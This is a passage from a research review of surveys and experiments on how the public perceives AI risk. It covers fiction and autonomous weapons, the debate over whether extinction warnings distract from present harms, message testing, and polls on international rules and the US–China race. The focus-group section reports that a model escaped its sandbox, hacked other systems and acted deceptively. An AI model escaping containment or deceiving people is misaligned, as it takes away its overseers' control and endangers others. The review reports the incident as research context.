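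Horowitz answered that the article had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons, so the useful test was whether good arguments for them could weaken that opposition. Some respondents had also read that autonomous weapons were no better than other weapons. Horowitz argued that because most people know little about these weapons, their views will depend on what politicians and campaigners tell them, and a survey without context records only a first reaction.

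Carpenter's question is the better guide to what people think before a political fight. Horowitz's scenarios are more useful for judging what could happen during one, but Horowitz tested mainly one side's arguments, and a real fight would include both sides'.

Changing the name of these weapons barely affected Americans' views of them, but views changed noticeably when the weapons seemed likely to save soldiers' lives. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it suggests that opponents of a ban would gain more by arguing that the technology is needed than by dismissing the danger as science fiction.

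### Dystopian stories and rebellion

Unlike these researchers, Jones and Paris (2018) showed people films, in three experiments with about 970 people in total, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. They studied stories about an unjust and overwhelmingly powerful ruler. The ruler could be a government or, in the definition Alliance for Peacebuilding quotes, some "other controlling entity", so a film in which machines rule over people would fit.

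In three experiments, Jones and Paris asked participants how far various actions are justified against a government that people see as unjust. In the first, they randomly split 272 adults recruited online into three groups. One read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, another did the same with *Divergent*, and a control group answered the questions before seeing anything. The second and third experiments used students and compared *The Hunger Games* with other material and with no media. The table gives the average ratings from all three experiments, on a scale from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

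| Action | No media | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story made people more tolerant of violence and other damaging acts, but had no effect on their view of peaceful disobedience. The increases are points on a scale, so they do not mean that an extra 6% or 7% of people came to support violence. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average rating for armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always".

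Violent images alone did not produce the effect. In the second experiment, students who watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films were not significantly more tolerant of political violence than students who watched nothing. In the third, reading and watching real news about violent protests in Thailand also had little effect. Jones and Paris conclude that the story's lesson matters. In *The Hunger Games*, that lesson is that ordinary people can rise up against unjust rulers.

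The evidence from Jones and Paris's third experiment is weaker than their summary suggests. Ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion each rose by about five points compared with no media, which could be due to chance. Jones and Paris also tested only for an increase, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant. They measured attitudes straight after the clips, so the experiment doesn't show how long any change lasted.

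Jones and Paris did not ask about technology, but their results are relevant to what a frightening film might teach. Many films about AI begin after the machines have taken over and follow the heroes who fight back. Audiences could learn from them that people should resist tyrants without learning that governments should regulate the technology beforehand. The results also don't support the idea that dark fiction makes people give up on politics. Trust in politicians did not fall, and agreement that democracy needs opposition and open argument rose slightly, from 77 to 81 on a similar scale.

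### Viewing habits and support for new technology

Americans who watch more science fiction have been more supportive of most technologies that researchers have asked about, including AI in general, gene editing, therapeutic cloning and robotic space probes. Autonomous weapons are an exception. The overall pattern is the opposite of what would be expected if science fiction mostly frightened people.

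A recent survey found the same pattern for technologies that don't exist. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to a computer and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both than people of similar age, education, politics and religious commitment. The link was about twice as strong for mind uploading as for changing other planets (0.31 against 0.16). Contrary to the ridicule argument, frequent viewers were also slightly more likely to think that people would develop the technology to make other planets habitable. People who followed science news closely were more supportive of both technologies and more likely to expect them.

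The researchers also asked viewers how absorbed they felt in science fiction, and those who felt more absorbed tended to be more supportive of remaking planets. But they gave anyone who rarely watched a score of zero, so the absorption score partly repeats the measure of viewing habits.

These are all correlations, and the most likely explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction. The surveys can't show that films make people more favourable to AI, but they make it harder to argue that films have turned the public against it, since the most exposed group is the most favourable. Supporting AI also doesn't mean opposing its regulation, since a fan of *Star Trek* could want a very capable AI built and also want a government to check that it is safe.

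### How far the findings on weapons apply to superintelligence

Fiction may influence views of superintelligence more than views of weapons. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that people, including experts, turn to stories when history offers few comparisons. People asked about autonomous weapons can think of landmines, drones or a computer that crashed at a bad moment. Superintelligence has no precedent, so they have fewer alternatives to stories like *The Terminator*. However, people now have much more experience of real AI than they had in 2013, and respondents who use a chatbot every day can reason from that experience as well as from films.

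The reasons for concern also differ. Many people object to autonomous weapons because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it works perfectly. Fear of superintelligence depends much more on a prediction that people could lose control of it. Ridicule can make a prediction seem far-fetched, but it has less effect on a moral objection. Carpenter's finding that the label did no harm is therefore only weak reassurance for people who campaign about superintelligence.

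Nearly all of this research is American, which is a serious gap when the policy in question is an international agreement. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* identifies the same gap in experiments on weapons, and adds that many of them used "terrorist" targets, which may have raised approval. None of the findings described here show how Chinese audiences, who have their own science fiction, respond to comparisons between AI and films.

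Researchers could test the effect of films directly by reminding a random half of their respondents of *The Terminator* and then asking everyone how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI, how worried they are and whether they would support a treaty. The reminder should lower respondents' estimates of the likelihood if films make the danger look silly, and raise their worry if films frighten people. The British robot survey described earlier could not separate these effects, because its interviewers mentioned the films to everyone.

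## Experiments on how AI risk is described to the public

People learn about dangerous AI from news reports and campaigners, and researchers can test the effect of these messages by showing a headline or an article to some people and not to others. Most of these experiments address either the worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does or the worry that they leave most people unmoved.

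### The distraction argument

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of this kind, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Lennard (2026) renewed the argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in September, days after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because people of different political views had begun to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms.

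The argument is strongest as a claim about institutions. A legislature has time for only a few bills on AI, and a foundation has a limited budget for research on it. If company heads persuade a government that the main danger is a future superintelligence, officials may spend their time on systems that nobody has built and rely on the companies for expertise. Meanwhile, the companies can go on selling products that discriminate or mislead. This could happen even if the executives believe what they say, which Lennard leaves open, and even if the public stays just as worried about discrimination.

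A simpler version concerns individuals. People have limited attention, so someone who has just read about extinction may worry less about biased software or lost jobs. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment.

### What extinction headlines did to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

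Respondents then rated various harms. In February, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about each harm's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answer compared with no headlines.

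| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale, +0.31 on a 1–10 scale |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale, +0.14 on a 1–10 scale |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale |
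| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by luck alone. After they corrected for this, only the two February results and the June result of +0.25 were clearly significant. The headlines made AI seem somewhat more capable of ending humanity. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they slightly increased it.

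The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not reappear in June, and the June results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the June sample was entirely American, so it is still possible that British readers reacted differently in May.

People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but expected both to have a similar impact if they occurred. When Hoes announced the results, she called the existential threat "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objected to the phrase but pointed out that it makes the finding more credible, since any bias Hoes had would have favoured the distraction argument.

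The experiments do not test the argument about institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Respondents rated each harm separately, so they could worry about all of them at once, whereas a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on hiring software. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, in which editors choose one story over another. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

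*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks beyond individuals and finds little support for the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from present harms. Attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk, though it might have been even greater without the warnings.

### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues, who doubt that extinction warnings move people to act, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents judged which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician.

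The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly choose the best and worst items from a short list. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and so saw each of the 18 messages about three times. Suppose a question shows messages A, B, C and D, and someone picks A as the most compelling and D as the least. Those two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. A message scores high if people often pick it as best, low if they often pick it as worst, and close to zero if they pick it about equally often as each. Unlike an ordinary rating scale, the method prevents people from calling everything important.

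Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. The mental health average was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Different extinction messages might also have done better.

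The ranking also doesn't show how persuasive the messages were overall, since one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to protest. Every respondent saw messages from the same pool and there was no untreated group, so Trippenbach and colleagues can't tell whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing or neither. They did not measure support for regulation, which could rise even among people who read the lowest-ranked message. People may also be wrong about what would move them. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own jobs with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

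The test also took place almost a year before the industry's warnings of autumn 2026, which may have changed how people react to the subject.

A randomised British trial from March 2026 avoids some of these problems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. The results were put on an index where the most mobilising harm, damage to the environment, scored 100. Job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show which texts led people to sign.

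Jobs ranked first in the American test but only near the middle in the British one, while extinction ranked last in both. The evidence that extinction ranks low is therefore stronger than the evidence that jobs rank high. The British index only ranks the harms, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, also included plans for an American study, but according to the essay, the United States still has no representative trial of this kind.

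### Death, exponential growth and personal reference

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings move so few people.

Mortality avoidance is people's tendency to avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, these reminders cause anxiety, which people defend against by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. If so, the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would catch people's attention but quickly lose it.

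People also tend to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying by the same factor, which is called exponential growth bias. Few people would guess that a quantity that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years. Many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on this kind of growth because they involve AI systems that build better AI systems. A reader who expects steady progress will find such a scenario unrealistic even if its reasoning is sound.

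The last is the self-reference effect, the finding from memory research that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues think the same is true of political messages. A parent can easily imagine a lonely child confiding in a chatbot, but a machine takeover has no such connection to anyone's life.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Their results also give reason to doubt that mortality avoidance explains much. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they scored better than messages about existential risk. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and the theme of children was one of the two most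 effective.

*The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, raises a similar difficulty because it seems to have mobilised people despite its subject. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in 1983 people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This reply relies on the self-reference effect and implies that people can face a deadly threat if it is familiar enough. Personal reference therefore fits their evidence best of the three explanations.

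Experiments give some support to the use of personal stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI risks. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than stories that relied on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. In the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, among people who knew little about the subject, writing a story about their own lives increased support by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading an expert's story did. Among the other participants, the difference was close to zero. If the same is true of AI, personal stories will do less to persuade people who have already followed the debate.

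Telling people that the danger is closer has had less effect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three randomly assigned groups of Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates made almost no difference to the 2,440 participants' support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing work, possibly because that forecast seemed more credible. An early date can make a threat feel both closer and less believable, so the two effects may partly cancel out. The results also suggest caution about Seismic's top theme, because people may say that messages about jobs would move them to act, but warnings of imminent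 job losses barely changed what these respondents wanted from government.

A simpler explanation for the weak response is that people think other problems are more urgent. Among Americans, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more. Many of them mentioned climate change. This does not rule out the psychological explanations, since someone who recoils from thoughts of death is unlikely to give that as a reason.

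### Fearful and hopeful warnings

A message that ranks last against others can still increase support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna Roniger, describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans, carried out for a master's degree at Oxford. It included an untreated group and measured support for regulation directly. Three other groups each read an article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope.

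The fearful article raised the perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and only a third as many rated it extremely low.

All three articles increased support for an AI agency like the FDA. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. The fearful article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. This fits the polls, where a sense of danger seemed to matter more for supporting a pause than for supporting moderate rules. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk about the risks.

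Readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. The hopeful article seems to have increased support for regulation partly because it was more credible and partly because it convinced readers that regulation could work. This suggests that people support regulation less when they find a risk hard to believe, as the claim about speculative risk would predict, but the evidence is weak because Roniger randomised the articles and not their credibility. The fearful article also still raised perceived risk more than the others did, despite being less credible.

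Believing in the risk was not enough to make people support regulation either. Roniger noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI than other participants did but supported regulating it less.

Roniger tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and she asks readers to treat the results with caution. She also wrote the articles herself and acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion. Because each tone had only one article, an especially clear paragraph in one of them could explain a difference that seems to come from fear or hope. The increase in support for an agency is more reliable because all three articles produced it.

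### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

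The rise from 50% to 70% in the median estimate of existential risk, mentioned earlier, overstates the change. People chose from seven probability bands, and the median moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject.

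| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Under the theory of mortality avoidance, newcomers to the subject should have recoiled from an hour about human extinction, but they did not. However, people who avoid thoughts of death would probably not have gone to an evening event for a book with "everyone dies" in its title, so the survey probably missed the people whose reactions would test the theory. Anyone who left early would also be missing from the matched group.

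Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement rose to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. These results can show that a talk strengthens existing support, but the audience included very few opponents to persuade. The survey also asked people to estimate the risk if AI companies proceed largely without outside interference, but not which rules they would accept to prevent that.

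### Speculative dangers and real incidents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2026 that randomly varies how realistic or speculative AI risk seems. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the claim that people support regulation less when the risk seems speculative. Half the participants could read about a loss of control over AI as a theoretical possibility, and the other half about the same outcome with evidence from real incidents. If the second group wanted stricter rules, that would support the claim.

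Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from focus groups held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a message. In July, the message was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

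Before the August sessions, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious judged that the effect on persuasion was sizeable.

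The August groups also mentioned science fiction much more often, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, possibly because the new script acknowledged that the risk sounded like a Hollywood film. Participants could evidently connect AI with films and still take the danger seriously, at least once they had heard about a real case.

Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, so this was not an experiment. The second script also dropped the three executives, whom conservatives may distrust, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with a more effective one that AI is dehumanising, so the incident may not explain all of the change. A few focus groups also can't show how common these reactions are among Americans.

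Participants in a randomised version may fill in the setting from science fiction they know, a problem that *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) warns of in experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. Two people could read the same theoretical account of a takeover and imagine different films, and some readers of the realistic account would still be thinking of *The Terminator*. Researchers would need to ask everyone how realistic the danger seemed, to check that the texts had changed this impression as intended.

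Making AI risk seem much more real might do little to increase approval of moderate rules. In July, when many participants still saw the catastrophic risks as conjecture, the groups supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The groups supported these policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

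## Surveys and experiments on support for international agreements

Engagious tested six policies, all of which the United States could adopt by itself. An international agreement would also require people to accept limits that their own government did not set alone, and to trust rival countries to keep to them. Public alarm can help produce such agreements only if frightened people want international rules as well as strict ones.

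### National and international rules in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg separated these two wishes with a conjoint experiment, in which survey respondents choose between policies whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

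Each policy had three features. It aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. In one pair, for example, the first was a national policy that government authorities would develop to strengthen people's safety, and the second was an international policy that technology firms would develop to strengthen innovation. Respondents chose one policy from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7.

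A person who picks the first proposal may care about safety, trust governments more than firms, or dislike international rules, and a single choice can't show which. But each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, for a total of about 128,000 pairs. Because the proposals' features varied at random, a consistent preference for the international ones must come from their being international.

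People chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They preferred government to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by roughly three points each. The table gives the differences by country, in percentage points.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
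| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |

The last column matters most for an agreement on superintelligence. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference, so the publics of the two leading AI powers favored international governance least. Allowing for sampling error, the true American preference for international rules probably lies between −0.9 and +1.7 points, and even the top of that range is only half the British figure.

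Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views depend on their country's competitive position, as they do on trade and the environment. People in a country that leads in AI have more to lose from shared limits. This is plausible, but the sample includes only two leading powers, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading in AI from that of being a very large country whose citizens are used to acting independently.

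Preferring national rules is also a much milder position than opposing international ones. Across the seven countries, even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. In China, who developed the rules mattered more to respondents than whether the rules were international. The estimates imply that they would choose an international safety rule developed by governments about 54% of the time, and a national innovation rule developed by technology firms about 46%.

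People favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, by 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense, since military AI endangers other countries more than workplace AI does. But the two leading powers were again exceptions, with Chinese respondents strongly preferring national rules for military AI and Americans still having no clear preference.

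None of the proposals concerned superintelligence or a loss of control over AI. Lundgren and Tallberg described international rules only as agreed by many countries, without naming the countries or explaining how anyone would check compliance. An American's answer might have depended on whether they pictured China signing a treaty and opening its data centres to inspection, or ignoring the treaty.

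### Why fear of AI may not produce support for a treaty

Before showing the proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk. Those who saw it as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than others did, but differed much less from them in their views on national and international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg measured internationalist outlook by asking respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People who agreed had a sizeable preference for international rules on AI, and people who disagreed had almost none.

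These are largely different groups of people. Respondents who saw more risk in AI were, if anything, slightly less internationalist (a correlation of −0.09). If many more people came to see AI as dangerous, demand for safety rules could therefore rise while demand for a treaty stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that public fear speeds up international cooperation by making voters ask for it.

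This evidence is limited in two ways. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the features of the proposals, not people's attitudes, so their experiment can't show how the same people would respond if they became more afraid. They also asked about risk in general, which for many people probably means losing a job or being watched, and national laws can deal with much of that. People who fear that an uncontrolled system could kill everyone have more reason to want international rules, because a system built abroad could kill them too.

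### The 2018 experiment on an arms race with China

An older American experiment, part of Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, did randomise exposure to alarming messages. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes the results. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the rest read one of three short news articles.

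The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead, and compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The article on the risk of war warned that the two countries might deploy military systems they could not control, and ended with Elon Musk calling competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" article gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or, if managed properly, a force for good.

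Respondents then rated their agreement with two policy statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

According to the Center for the Governance of AI, the article on the risk of war reduced agreement with investing in military AI by 27%. The articles otherwise changed readers' views very little. The nationalist article did not increase support for military investment, which was 48% among its readers and 49% among people who read no article. Support for cooperation was between 46% and 51% in all four groups.

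That figure is the drop in the average score relative to its starting value, not a drop of 27 percentage points. The researchers scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The full tables in Center for the Governance of AI (2019) show that the average fell by roughly 0.17 points, from about 0.61 to about 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

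Even this small effect is uncertain. The common humanity article described the danger in the same words, yet 50% of its readers supported military investment, about as many as in the group that read nothing. If the danger had changed people's minds, both articles should have changed them. Musk's mention of a world war may have caused the effect, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning. Three articles and two statements made six comparisons, so one result could also be due to chance.

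Many people supported both more military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people's views on military investment barely predicted their views on cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI also reports that 29% of those who supported cooperation supported more military investment, which is a large group but smaller than such a weak correlation would suggest. According to the Center's *Appendix C*, readers of the article on the risk of war saw slightly more conflict between the two policies (a correlation of −0.12).

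A person can consistently hold both views, for instance if she thinks China will negotiate only with a strong opponent. But Chinese officials would see the new weapons as well as the offer to talk. A president who wanted to do only one could also cite public support for it.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it took place four years before ChatGPT's release and concerned military AI rather than superintelligence. Respondents also doubted that cooperation would happen. On average, they gave a 48% chance that the two countries could cooperate to make AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could do so to stop AI surveillance from violating privacy.

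### The race with China as an argument against regulation

Since 2018, politicians and companies have often used the race with China to argue against rules on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. In advice to the American government that year, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

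President Donald Trump has used the same argument against the slowdown that company heads called for in September 2026, saying that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Abiri argues that the argument works only if a lead won through speed lasts, rules slow developers considerably, and the extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets an advantage that soon disappears.

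A supporter of the race could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. If China is only slightly behind, the United States could lose its lead after even a short delay. For anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, a lead of a few months might be enough. Abiri would have to rely on the third assumption to reply. A country that removes its safeguards to finish first may build a system it can't control, and winning the race would not protect it from that system.

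Abiri's case against the second assumption is harder to judge. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. It is doubtful that findings about cleaner car engines would apply if a government made an AI company wait months before training its next model.

The race argument, like the objection to an American moratorium, is much weaker against rules that China also follows. But officials who see AI as a contest are likely to suspect that a rival will cheat, and Abiri blames this view of AI for reducing international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

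People's views of an agreement may also depend on which country they think is ahead. In Pew Research Center's June survey, reported in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were not sure. In 2018, similarly, 53% of Americans rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, while 46% said the same of US research. Someone who believes China is ahead may think an agreement to stop would make China's lead permanent, although American systems were narrowly ahead in Abiri's comparison.

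### Polls on safety and American leadership

American polls on the AI race seem to contradict each other. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults conducted that spring. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win.

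In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if this meant giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

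The RAND and Change Research results conflict mostly because the questions differed. RAND asked how important leadership was without mentioning any trade-off, while Change Research asked people to choose between leadership and other goals. A voter can rate leadership a 10 and still give it up for something she values more. Change Research found both attitudes in a single survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025. A majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's development of AI, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

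Pew's figure for leadership is much lower than RAND's mostly because the two surveys used different scales. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. The 77% who called it at least somewhat important is close to the 72% who gave it a 6 or more in RAND's survey. Neither organisation asked people to weigh leadership against safety.

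AP-NORC's autumn 2026 poll came closer to a comparison by asking about several government priorities on one scale. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important. It ranked behind economic growth and the environment, and far behind keeping AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that protecting workers scored about as high as human control. This ranking helps explain why most voters pick safety when pollsters make them choose.

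*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that most respondents in a Public First poll for Politico saw AI as a danger to humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that danger. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

The likely reason is that Politico's respondents had to give up more. A voter may hope that stricter rules will barely slow development, as Abiri argues, whereas a slowdown does so by definition. At the other extreme is the Fox News poll in Balara's report, where voters overwhelmingly preferred careful development to racing. Careful development sounds as if it requires little sacrifice, and few people want to favor haste. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would accept some risk to their country's lead for safety, but that the majority shrinks as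 the sacrifice becomes clearer.

Party and age divide Americans more on the importance of American leadership in AI than on fear of AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over but only 26% of those under 30. RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership more important, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, information about the dangers of AI would probably do little to reduce it.

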